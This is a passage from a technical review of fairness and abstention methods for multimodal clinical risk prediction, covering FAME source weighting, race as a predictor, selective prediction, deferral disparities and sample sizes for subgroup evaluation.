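The constant *c* controls how much accuracy the model may lose in exchange for a smaller gap between patient groups. The gap can be a difference in sensitivity, false positive rate or overall error. Adversarial training instead penalizes the model when a second network can identify the patient's group from the model's embedding, so the model learns embeddings that make the group harder to identify.

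Pfohl and colleagues (2021) warn that penalizing a model for differences between groups often helps no group and can make predictions worse for all of them. If one group's records contain less information, the model may be unable to improve its predictions for that group. It can then reduce the penalty only by making more errors for other groups.

### How FAME weights tables, notes and demographics

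FAME, the 2025 model by Hooman and colleagues, combines an error penalty with weights for each data source. It uses the first 24 hours of ICU data in MIMIC-III and works as follows:

1. Separate encoders turn demographics, tables and notes into three embeddings of 256 numbers each. A model called BEHRT processes the structured data, and BioClinicalBERT processes the notes.
2. A small classifier attached to each embedding predicts the outcome from that source alone. After each pass through the training data, the software calculates the classifier's error rate for every patient group.
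3. The software converts these error rates into an error-disparity index for each source and gives sources with a lower index more weight.
4. A learned gate scales each of the 768 numbers in the weighted embeddings, and a final layer predicts the outcome.
5. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus 0.8 times the error disparity of the combined model.

For a group *s*, the index compares the group's error rate, ER_s, with the overall error rate, OER:

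EDDI_s = (ER_s − OER) / max(OER, 1 − OER)

For an attribute with |*S*| groups, the combined index is:

EDDI = √(Σ EDDI_s²) / |*S*|

Squaring prevents positive and negative differences from canceling out. If the overall error rate is 10%, and two groups have rates of 8% and 16%, their indices are −0.022 and 0.067, and the combined index is 0.035. FAME averages the combined index over age, ethnicity and insurance, the three attributes it tested. It did not test sex or language.

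The weight of source *m* then changes by this rule:

new *w*_m = old *w*_m + 0.5 × (highest EDDI of any source − EDDI_m)

Suppose the indices are 0.06 for demographics, 0.035 for tables and 0.02 for notes. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, then move from one third each to 0.323, 0.335 and 0.342. In the experiments, the weight for demographics fell during training, while the weights for tables and notes rose.

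The classifiers in the second step are never trained, so their errors may be a poor measure of how fairly a source could predict the outcome. For example, if an untrained classifier predicted survival for everyone, its error rate in each group would equal that group's death rate, and the index would measure differences in mortality between groups.

The index also does not separate missed cases from false alarms. In a group of 100 patients with 10 deaths, a model has a 10% error rate whether it misses every death and raises no false alarms or catches every death and raises 10 false alarms. The researchers separately reported the equalized-odds gap, which covers sensitivity but combines it with the false positive rate.

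### What FAME achieved

These are the results for predicting death in the ICU, with both gaps averaged over the three attributes:

| Model | AUPRC | Error disparity | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all sources | 0.74 | 1.39% | 6.91% |
| Demographics removed | 0.71 | 0.79% | 5.80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.75 | 2.40% | 9.91% |
| FPM | 0.74 | 6.94% | 14.10% |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.74 | 8.84% | 16.10% |
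| FAME, source weights without the gate | 0.69 | 1.66% | 7.00% |
| FAME, gate without the source weights | 0.40 | 6.82% | 15.53% |
| FAME | 0.82 | 0.44% | 4.25% |

FPM compresses patient records in a way meant to represent groups fairly. FairEHR-CLP trains on pairs of records that have the same medical history but different demographics. These two methods and adversarial training all had larger gaps between patient groups than giving all sources equal weight.

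FAME had the best results in the table, but the source weights alone do not explain them. Without the gate, the source weights gave slightly larger gaps and a lower AUPRC than equal weights. The gate alone was much worse, and only combining it with the source weights helped. A model that used only notes was close to FAME, with an AUPRC of 0.78 and an equalized-odds gap of 4.80%.

For mechanical ventilation, FAME had the smallest equalized-odds gap (0.55%), but its error disparity (2.77%) was higher than with demographics removed (1.29%) or with adversarial training (1.73%). Its near-zero gaps for long stays probably reflect the likely leakage in that task, because a model that makes no errors has no gaps between patient groups.

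The comparison with other methods averages over age, ethnicity and insurance. Hooman and colleagues reported results for each attribute only for versions of their own model. Averaged over the three outcomes, the full model had an equalized-odds gap of 0.8% for ethnicity, compared with 10.9% without the gate. For age and insurance, the gaps were slightly larger with the gate than without it. The main results do not give each group's sensitivity, so they cannot show whether FAME found more of the deaths in the worst-served group or missed more in the best-served one.

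### Recalibration and thresholds by group

A hospital can also recalibrate a finished model by fitting a separate curve for each group to map predicted risks to observed frequencies. This needs enough patients in each group, and it cannot make the model better at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients within a group.

A single recalibration curve can improve accuracy for the largest patient group while reducing it for others. Tan and colleagues fitted one curve to 200 patients after adding data from another hospital. When the added hospital was the least helpful choice, recalibration turned an average accuracy loss of 3.4 points for white patients into a gain of 1.2. But the loss grew from 3.4 to 13.0 points for patients in the "Other" category, and from 4.1 to 5.9 for Black patients. White patients were the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals. The estimates for the smaller groups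 vary widely, and Tan and colleagues did not test a separate curve for each group.

Setting a different alert threshold for each group can equalize sensitivity, but equalizing the false positive rate as well usually makes some patients worse off. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 10%, the model can reach a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 60% in group B. If both groups must have that false positive rate and equal sensitivity, sensitivity can be at most 60%. Closing the gap this way is called levelling down, because the model misses more patients in group A and nobody in group B benefits. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses would also narrow a gap, and recommends reporting each group's performance alongside the gap.

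Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured levelling down on US census data. Thresholds that equalized sensitivity and false positive rates across groups lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both in the whole population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. The tasks included predicting income and employment, so the loss may differ in size in hospitals, but the geometric reason for it is the same.

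Levelling down is avoidable in principle. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes setting a minimum for each group, such as a sensitivity of 70%, and making other groups worse off only when necessary. A hospital can meet the minimum by lowering the alert threshold for any group below it, but this causes more false alarms. If staff can follow up only a fixed number of alerts, extra alerts for one group also displace alerts for another. Better predictions avoid this trade-off. In tests on medical images, *MultiFair* (2025), which adjusts training for both patient groups and data sources, increased sensitivity for Asian, Black and white patients in one dataset. Its racial gap of 5.9 points was not the smallest among the methods compared, so ranking them by gap alone would have hidden this improvement.

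### The dispute over using race

The statistical case for including race is that the same measurements can indicate different risks in different groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses diabetes screening as an example. For one hypothetical patient, a model without race predicts a risk of 1.9%, although only 1.3% of similar patients of the same race have diabetes. Using this model would lead to unnecessary screening for some patients. It also underestimates the risk of others, who would then miss screening that would benefit them. Including race corrects both errors.

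Using race as a model input differs from using it to set decision thresholds. If predictions are calibrated for every group, separate thresholds can lead to different decisions for patients with the same risk, unlike a single threshold. But if a model without race predicts half the true risk for one group, lowering that group's threshold from 20% to 10% leads to the same decisions as correcting the predictions and keeping the threshold at 20%.

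Critics object that race is a social rather than biological category, and that using it in clinical algorithms may perpetuate or worsen unequal care. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes a movement to remove race from these algorithms, including a 2021 recommendation to drop it as a predictor of kidney disease. It also notes that many people find the use of race in risk assessment offensive. Another objection is that anti-discrimination law often restricts treating people differently because of their race, which race-specific thresholds do explicitly.

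*What is the general Welfare?* replies that a social category can still help predict illness. It adds that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would be willing to give up to reduce racial disparities, and that few studies have measured how removing race changes those disparities. The reply is convincing when the label measures illness, but if the label records unequal access to care, including race can help a model reproduce that inequality more precisely.

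The benefit of including race may also be small. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that predictions without race were substantially miscalibrated, but that correcting them brought limited net benefit. Most patients whose screening decision changed were close to the risk threshold, where screening and not screening are about equally good. If the threshold is 1.5%, wrongly screening a patient with a 1.3% risk does little harm. Failing to screen someone with a 10% risk would matter more than 40 times as much. The finding applies to one screening decision, and the benefit could be greater where errors in predicted risk are larger.

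*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) suggests, as a compromise, training the model with race and then setting race's contribution to zero before use. Correlated inputs are then less likely to absorb the effect of race during training. Removing race's contribution is straightforward in that study's model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, but the resulting risks may be miscalibrated for some groups. A fusion model has no single contribution to remove, because notes can reveal race and the layers mix the sources together.

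In FAME, removing all demographic data reduced the gaps but lowered AUROC for death from 0.93 to 0.90, compared with weighting all sources equally. This provides little evidence about race itself, because the removed data included age, an important predictor of death. Runquist proposes criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry as a variable, which would let a hospital consider each use separately.

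### When group labels are missing or unreliable

Many of these methods require each patient's group label during training, and separate thresholds require it for every new patient. In Tomar's experiments, hiding all the labels made the methods that depended on them identical to ordinary training, while hiding only some had less effect. The audit's choice of method changed in 37% of comparisons with missing labels, but it also changed in 54% of comparisons in which every label was available and only the random seed differed. The seed also affected which people the software sampled, so the 54% reflects differences in sampling as well as randomness in training.

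A hospital still needs group labels to measure gaps. Tomar hid them from the training methods but used all of them to choose and evaluate the models. A hospital that lacks labels for most patients could similarly collect reliable ones for a test sample. The sample would need to include people who rarely use the hospital, because they are more likely to have no recorded race.

A developer can also estimate missing group labels, but errors in the estimates make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% in one group and 60% in another, and each group has the same number of patients with the outcome. If the estimates put 20% of each group's patients in the other group, and these errors are unrelated to how well the model works for a patient, the measured sensitivities are 76% and 64%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

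Combining small or unlabeled groups can also hide poor performance for some of the patients in them. In the 2021 study by Pfohl and colleagues, the "Other" category at Stanford included American Indian and Pacific Islander patients as well as people whose race was unknown or who declined to state it. Training for the worst-off group could improve a model's average performance for this category, yet the model could still predict poorly for some of the people in it. Pfohl and colleagues mention an alternative in which a second model finds patients with high losses and group DRO gives them more weight. This needs no demographic labels, but it can also select patients whose outcomes are just hard to predict.

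### Tests with a source absent

Researchers have barely tested whether these methods narrow demographic gaps when a source is missing. FAME learns one weight per source and applies it to every patient, including those without notes, and Hooman and colleagues did not test it with a source removed. They did test their later routing model with sources hidden, but the published evaluation focuses on performance by diagnosis, not by demographic group. Sampath and colleagues hid sources and reported results by race and sex, but did not apply a method to narrow the gaps.

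REMIND and the excess-loss method of Konti and colleagues train on incomplete records. A hospital always knows which data sources a patient's record contains, even when it does not know the patient's race. However, improving predictions for patients without notes does not necessarily improve them for every demographic group among those patients. The closest test of this is the debiasing experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Their method raised AUROC in every age and severity group when notes and other sources were missing, but AUROC does not measure how many more at-risk patients a hospital would flag at its alert threshold.

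A developer could apply worst-group training to groups defined by both demographics and which data sources are available, but many of these groups would contain too few patients, as combinations of race and insurance do.

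## Letting the model decline uncertain cases

When a patient's record contains too little information for a reliable prediction, a model can withhold its estimate and refer the case to a clinician. This practice, known as abstention or selective prediction, could guard against errors when a data source is missing or when the training data included few similar patients, because predictions are often less certain in these cases. But abstention helps only if the model is uncertain about the predictions it gets wrong.

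### Uncertainty, thresholds and coverage

A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted risk *p*:

H(*p*) = −*p* · ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy, H(*p*), peaks at 0.69 when the predicted risk *p* is 50% and falls toward zero as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. The hospital chooses a threshold τ. If H(*p*) is at most τ, the model shows its prediction. Otherwise it defers, and a clinician decides without seeing a prediction. Coverage is the share of patients who get a prediction, so lowering τ lowers coverage.

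A curve of performance against coverage shows how well the model does on the cases it does not defer. Suppose 20 of 100 predictions are wrong and the model defers 20 cases. If 12 of the deferred predictions are wrong, accuracy on the other 80 rises from 80% to 90%. If 4 are wrong, as random deferral would produce on average, accuracy stays at 80%. If only 1 is wrong, accuracy drops to about 76%, because the model has deferred mostly correct predictions.

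The curve also depends on the performance measure. The 100 invented patients in the first section had predicted risks of 70%, 20% or 5%, with entropies of 0.61, 0.50 and 0.20. The model defers the 70% group first because its entropy is highest.

| Patients kept | Coverage | Deaths among them | Wrong at a 50% cut-off | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10 | 8.0% | 0.86 |
| Risks of 20% and 5% | 90% | 4 | 4.4% | 0.72 |
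| Risk of 5% only | 60% | 1 | 1.7% | 0.50 |

The error rate falls as the model defers more patients, but so does AUROC, because the high-risk patients it defers were the easiest to tell apart from the rest. A falling AUROC therefore does not prove that abstention is harmful. The example also shows a weakness of entropy for rare outcomes. The patient who died despite a predicted risk of 5% is among the last the model would defer, because entropy measures only how close a risk is to 50%. A risk of 5% has the same entropy whether it comes from a full record or a nearly empty one.

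How often a model abstains is weak evidence of its safety. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) lists better evidence, including a higher error rate among deferred cases and a measured benefit from physician review of those cases. There is some evidence of a benefit for clinical text. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Popat and Ive that detected depression from discharge summaries and dementia from patients' descriptions of a scene. Their best model outperformed earlier ones by referring about 15% of cases to experts. But expert help improves results even when a model chooses cases at random. If a model is 80% accurate and experts correctly decide a random 15% of cases, overall accuracy rises to 83%.

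### Abstention across 25 conditions

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested abstention using tables and chest X-rays, but no notes, from the Boston data. The models identified 25 conditions in ICU patients who had both tables and X-rays. MedFuse, the main fusion model, encodes each source separately and joins the results. Selective AUROC summarizes AUROC over the whole range of coverage, and calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points.

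| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.54 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.32 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| MedFuse, rare positives upweighted | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |
| MedFuse, group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.31 |

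Abstention lowered the average AUROC of all five models with ordinary training. All three fusion models still had a higher selective AUROC than either single-source model, and abstention lowered MedFuse's AUROC less (by 0.034) than the tables-only model's (by 0.056). Lechuga López and colleagues' claim that fusion "substantially degrades selective prediction" is therefore stronger than their results support.

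MedFuse's overall calibration error was low, but its error was large for patients who had the conditions. It averaged 49.20 points for these patients and 8.86 for patients without the conditions. For the category "other upper respiratory disease", the overall error was 0.68 points, but the error for patients who had the disease was 92.06. In MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra, conditions with larger errors among the patients who had them also tended to have worse results when the model could abstain.

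When calibration is measured only among patients who have a rare condition, the error can be large even if the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose 8% of patients have a condition and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the others. A model that gives everyone a risk of 8% is perfectly calibrated, yet its error among patients with the condition is 92 percentage points, because all of them have it. These patients are still a problem for abstention, because a risk of 8% has an entropy of only 0.28, so the model would keep these missed cases instead of deferring them.

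Upweighting makes errors on patients with rare conditions count more during training. In the ideal case, a weight of 9 multiplies the predicted odds by 9, which turns a risk of 10% into 50% and a risk of 50% into 90%. Patients keep the same order by risk, but the order of deferral changes. The patient who started at 50% goes from the most uncertain prediction to one of the more confident, and the patient who started at 10% becomes the most uncertain. This probably explains why upweighting barely changed AUROC but raised selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764. Upweighting also inflates the risks, which fits the rise in calibration error from 2.08 to 4.88. Temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by one constant, does not change the order of deferral for each condition, and selective AUROC stayed the same.

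Lechuga López and colleagues describe the benefit of upweighting as small and rarely significant, though the average gain in selective AUROC was not small and selective AUPRC rose even more, from 0.396 to 0.532. The published margins around selective AUROC are wide, about 0.14 for MedFuse and 0.10 with upweighting, so the average is weak evidence about any single condition.

### A model trained to be uncertain

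The same three researchers obtained better results with MedCertAIn, a version of MedFuse that predicts death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours in the ICU. MedCertAIn learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, and averages predictions over that range. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) used 6,215 patients with both tables and X-rays, including 1,242 in the test set.

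Its training also includes 5,347 examples on which the model should be uncertain. Most are copies of real records that have been damaged, for example by adding noise to the measurements or blurring the X-ray. The other 862 are real patients for whom a separate model found an unusually poor match between the tables and the X-ray. The training objective penalizes confident predictions on all of these examples.

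MedCertAIn's AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.857 when it could abstain on uncertain cases, while plain MedFuse's fell from 0.819 to 0.659 on the same task. AUPRC followed the same pattern, rising from 0.498 to 0.599 for MedCertAIn and falling from 0.466 to 0.203 for MedFuse. This suggests that MedCertAIn stayed confident about some of the highest-risk patients, whereas MedFuse deferred them early. Damaged records alone produced an AUROC with abstention of 0.841, so they account for most of the gain over MedFuse.

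Abstention helped here but not in the study of 25 conditions, and the choice of task does not explain the difference. Abstention lowered plain MedFuse's AUROC far more when the model predicted death (by 0.160) than when it identified conditions (by 0.034). The training method clearly matters, but the researchers tested MedCertAIn only on death, so it might not help with rare diagnoses. MedCertAIn also needed both data sources, since abstention lowered its AUROC from 0.825 to 0.807 when it had only tables. It deferred better than MedFuse but was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 4.32 points compared with 3.22.

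The benefit also differed by age:

| Patients | MedFuse, AUROC | MedFuse, selective | MedCertAIn, AUROC | MedCertAIn, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–45 | 0.803 | 0.559 | 0.824 | 0.723 |
| Aged 45–60 | 0.788 | 0.554 | 0.811 | 0.730 |
| Over 60 | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.832 | 0.863 |
| Men | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.810 | 0.832 |
| Women | 0.806 | 0.609 | 0.827 | 0.842 |

MedCertAIn had a higher selective AUROC than MedFuse in every group. But compared with MedCertAIn without deferral, deferring cases improved AUROC only for patients over 60, and the gap between the oldest and youngest groups grew from 0.008 to 0.140. Part of this may be noise, because selective AUROC averages over deferral rates from 0% to 99%. At 99%, only about 12 of the 1,242 test patients remain. Few of them are young, and fewer still are young patients who died. A hospital that could review a fifth of cases would need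 the results at a 20% deferral rate instead.

### Uncertainty when a source is missing or damaged

Declining uncertain cases can protect patients with missing notes only if the missing notes make the model less certain. The probabilistic fusion method of Palo and colleagues guarantees this for the model's internal estimate. Each source makes that estimate more certain, so removing one cannot lower its variance as long as the other sources keep their weights.

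The predicted risk does not reflect this internal variance, so a hospital that deferred cases based on the entropy of the risk would lose that information. It could use the variance instead, but Palo and colleagues did not test whether it matches how often the final predictions are wrong.

Entropy can fall when a source is missing. In the earlier invented example, a patient with a worrying note had a predicted risk of 65% (entropy 0.65). Without the note, zero-filling gave a risk of 14% (entropy 0.40), so the model became more confident because it lost the evidence of high risk. The correct risk without the note, 21%, also has a lower entropy (0.51) than the risk with it. If notes are missing at random and the model gives the correct risk for each combination of available sources, average entropy across patients cannot fall when notes are missing, but it can still fall for patients whose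 missing notes were worrying.

Damaged sources are harder to handle, because the software has no indication that anything is wrong. As Palo and colleagues added noise to ECGs, the average reliability weight first fell from 0.447 to 0.357, as it should. With severe noise, it rose to 0.513, and the variance dropped from 5.3 to 3.3. The model assigned more certainty to ECGs that were mostly less informative, while its AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.745.

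A hospital could have the model decline every case that lacks a data source instead of estimating uncertainty, but this rule would leave most stays in Jandoubi and Akhloufi's test set without a prediction because they had no radiology report.

### How clinicians respond to a deferral

Simulations of abstention usually assume that clinicians treat a deferred case as they would without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and chose whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong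 predictions.

The results below cover only the decisions where the model's prediction was wrong, plus a small share of correct predictions that the researchers also withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

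Withholding predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. The study also used written cases, which lack the pressures of a ward. Still, a hospital cannot assume that patients will get the same care when the model defers as they would without the tool.

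### Who gets deferred

If a model defers one patient group more often, that group benefits less from the tool and waits longer for decisions. In the earlier example, 90% of group A and 60% of group B have notes. If the model defers 10% of patients with notes and 40% of those without, it defers 13% of group A and 22% of group B. If each review takes four hours, the average added wait per patient is 31 minutes in group A and 53 minutes in group B. Accuracy measured only on patients the model does not defer would not show this difference.

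No one seems to have published deferral rates by demographic group for models that use both tables and notes from real hospital patients. The closest figures come from 1,000 simulated patients in *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026). The model in that study combined tables, images and text, and flagged the quarter of patients with the most uncertain estimates. It flagged 35.7% of patients from rural and primary care facilities, compared with 13.1% of those from large specialist hospitals.

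The simulation largely built in this difference, because it removed images for 45% of the rural and primary care patients and 10% of the specialist hospital patients, and the fusion formula treats a missing source as adding almost no certainty. Uncertainty was 42% higher without images. Anthonio and colleagues present high uncertainty as a way to find underserved patients. But a hospital that used it for deferral would withhold predictions nearly three times as often from the rural and primary care group, even though the model was slightly more accurate for that group (85.5%) than for the specialist hospital group (82.6%).

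A model can also harm a group by deferring its cases too rarely. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that could defer cases on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. Average accuracy rose as the models deferred more cases, but the worst-served group gained less than the others or became less accurate. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid and miss, with high confidence, patients who have fluid but no tube and may still need a diagnosis.

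Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group once they had trained the model with group DRO to be about equally accurate across groups. This approach may be hard to apply in hospitals, because group DRO has rarely beaten ordinary training on health records.

Language models may also decline to answer more often for some patient groups than for others. *Hearsay* (2026) asked three general-purpose models to diagnose medical images that were not attached. In six of nine combinations of model and image type, whether the model refused or invented a diagnosis depended significantly on the patient's stated demographics. These were not risk models, but the result shows that a model may not be equally cautious for every patient when a source is missing.

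If group B's records contain less information, equalizing deferral rates would mean showing less reliable predictions for group B or withholding useful ones from group A. Faster review of deferred cases would reduce the delay for group B without either drawback.

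## Testing a model before clinical use

A hospital can test a combined model on its own past records, then at a second hospital, and then on live data without showing clinicians its predictions. Testing on past records costs the least, but it can make a model look better than it is. The hospital can prevent much of this overestimation by making several choices before seeing any results.

### Fixing the use, the threshold and the groups

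Which errors matter most depends on what staff will do when the model flags a patient. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) consider three uses in *KAISEN*, an audit procedure they tested on synthetic data. A patient whom a readmission model misses goes home without extra support, while a false alarm takes up some nursing visits, so they give priority to reducing missed cases. They do the same for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but at a fixed alarm rate, because staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them. When a model predicts death, a false alarm can do serious harm, for example by prompting a premature conversation with the family about the goals of treatment.

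The alert threshold expresses this trade-off as a number. If a hospital flags patients with a risk above 20%, it accepts up to four unnecessary reviews to find one patient who will have the outcome. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) warn against choosing the threshold by a purely statistical rule, because the rule would give a different threshold in another sample of the same population. They recommend testing a range of clinically acceptable thresholds.

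The hospital also has to decide what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a widely used sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The share of correct alerts also fell, from 14.5% to 4%. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences when a new score appears every hour.

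The list of patient groups, including any combinations and diagnoses of interest, should also be final before the test. The test data should be final by then too, and they are no longer independent once developers have looked at them. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, the researchers had already examined their 30% hold-out sample in an earlier analysis, so they used it only for exploratory results.

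### Rebuilding what the model could have known

For each prediction time *T*, the model should receive only the data the live system would have delivered by then. The triage study set *T* to when the nurse finalized the triage record, ignored everything recorded later, and counted outcomes over the next 72 hours. It also excluded patients who had already had the outcome. In their forecasting tasks, Peng and colleagues add a gap between *T* and the start of the outcome window, so that a warning counts only if it leaves staff time to act.

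They also keep all of a patient's visits in the same part of the data. Otherwise a model could be trained on one admission and tested on the next, whose notes may include text that clinicians copied from the earlier ones.

The test should include every patient who would get a prediction on the ward, even those with no notes. Jandoubi and Akhloufi kept such patients and gave the text branch a fixed placeholder for the missing report. A hospital can check its inclusion rules by asking whether staff could apply each one at time *T*. At hour 48, staff can apply "has been in the ICU for 48 hours" but not "has a discharge summary", because the summary is only written around the time the patient leaves.

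### Masking at random and in realistic patterns

The hospital should mask each source. For notes, this means running the masking test described earlier on every patient who has them. The test compares the same patients with and without their notes, so any change comes from the model's response to losing the text. Hooman and colleagues also check which parts of their model the prediction relies on more when a source is missing. If most of the weight shifts to a single narrow pathway, they treat the prediction as fragile even before checking its accuracy.

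The second way is to hide notes at the rates at which they go missing in the hospital. The evaluator estimates these rates for each kind of patient, by group, ward, severity and time since admission. If one software feed carries both radiology reports and progress notes, the test should also hide them together. Unlike uniform masking, this method reproduces differences between groups that arise because some groups lack notes more often.

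Neither method can reproduce unrecorded reasons for missing notes, so an evaluation also needs separate results for patients who really have none. Suppose that, among group B patients with the outcome, a model flags 62% when the evaluator masks their notes but only 55% of those who never had notes. The 7-point gap comes from differences between these two sets of patients, and better handling of missing text alone might not remove it.

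### The table of groups and availability patterns

The results belong in a table with one row, or cell, for each combination of patient group and availability pattern. Besides sensitivity, false positives and calibration, the table should include net benefit, which combines correct and false alerts at the chosen threshold *p*ₜ:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)] / number of patients

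At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit calculation subtracts a quarter of a true positive for each false positive. A net benefit of 30 per 1,000 patients is equivalent to finding 30 patients with the outcome and having no false positives.

The table below extends the earlier invented example in which group B has fewer and less informative notes. Each group has 5,000 patients, and 8% of patients in every cell have the outcome. The tables-only model has a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 12% throughout.

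| Group and sources | Patients | With the outcome | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False positive rate | Average predicted risk | Net benefit per 1,000, combined | Net benefit per 1,000, tables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with notes | 4,500 | 360 | 80% (±4) | 12% | 8% | 36 | 24 |
| A, no notes | 500 | 40 | 55% (±15) | 10% | 5% | 21 | 24 |
| B, with notes | 3,000 | 240 | 72% (±6) | 12% | 8% | 30 | 24 |
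| B, no notes | 2,000 | 160 | 55% (±8) | 10% | 5% | 21 | 24 |

Across all 10,000 patients, the combined model has a net benefit of 31 per 1,000, compared with 24 for the tables-only model. But the tables-only model is better for the 2,500 patients without notes. The combined model also underestimates these patients' risk, predicting 5% on average when 8% have the outcome. Net benefit depends on how common the outcome is, so it is better suited to comparing models within the same patient group than to comparing different groups.

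The tables-only column matters because a combined model costs more to run and has more ways to fail. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that a multimodal system should have to beat the best single-source test and withstand missing data. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), adding notes to tables raised AUROC by 2.5 percentage points and AUPRC by 5.4, although notes alone were barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). The model relies on tables when notes are unavailable, and the average gain does not show whether it then does as well as a model built for tables alone.

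### How many patients the test needs

If *n* patients in a cell have the outcome and the model's sensitivity is *s*, the 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

If a model's estimated sensitivity is 0.75 based on 50 patients with the outcome, the 95% confidence interval is about ±12 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide (±5), which requires 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 288 patients with the outcome.

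If 8% of patients have the outcome, a hospital needs 3,600 patients to observe 288 outcomes. If 35% of a group lack notes, the hospital needs about 10,300 patients from that group to get 3,600 without notes. This assumes that the outcome is equally common with and without notes. If only 4% of patients without notes have it, the hospital needs twice as many patients from the group. Deterioration on general wards affects up to 5% of patients, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. At a 5% rate, the hospital would need about 16,500 patients from the group.

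Comparing two groups takes even more data, because both estimates are uncertain. If each estimate has an interval of ±5 points, the interval for the gap is about ±7. A hospital would need about 536 patients with the outcome in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the earlier gap between sensitivities of 77.5% and 70%. At an outcome rate of 8%, that is about 6,700 patients per group.

Estimating a false positive rate takes fewer patients than estimating sensitivity, since most patients do not have the outcome, but assessing calibration often takes more. Whittle and colleagues calculated the sample sizes needed to test a COVID-19 model for which 43% of patients had the outcome. Estimating sensitivity at a 30% threshold with an interval of ±5 points required 413 patients. Estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious, required 949.

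A sample that is large enough overall can still contain very few patients from a small group. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, the recommended minimum for developing a model of acute kidney injury was 511 patients, of whom about 40 would be Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian. Even the full dataset of 20,413 had only 508 Asian patients. A hospital can use more years of records, pool data with other hospitals, or deliberately include more patients from small groups and correct for this in the overall results.

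### Cells too small to judge

Some patient subgroups will stay small whatever the hospital does. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race or ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients. Evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other".

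Some audits report error rates only for groups above a minimum size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. With 30 positive cases, the confidence interval around a sensitivity of 75% is still about ±15 percentage points. Repeat visits by the same patients add to the uncertainty. One group in that study had 31 readmitted visits from only 24 patients.

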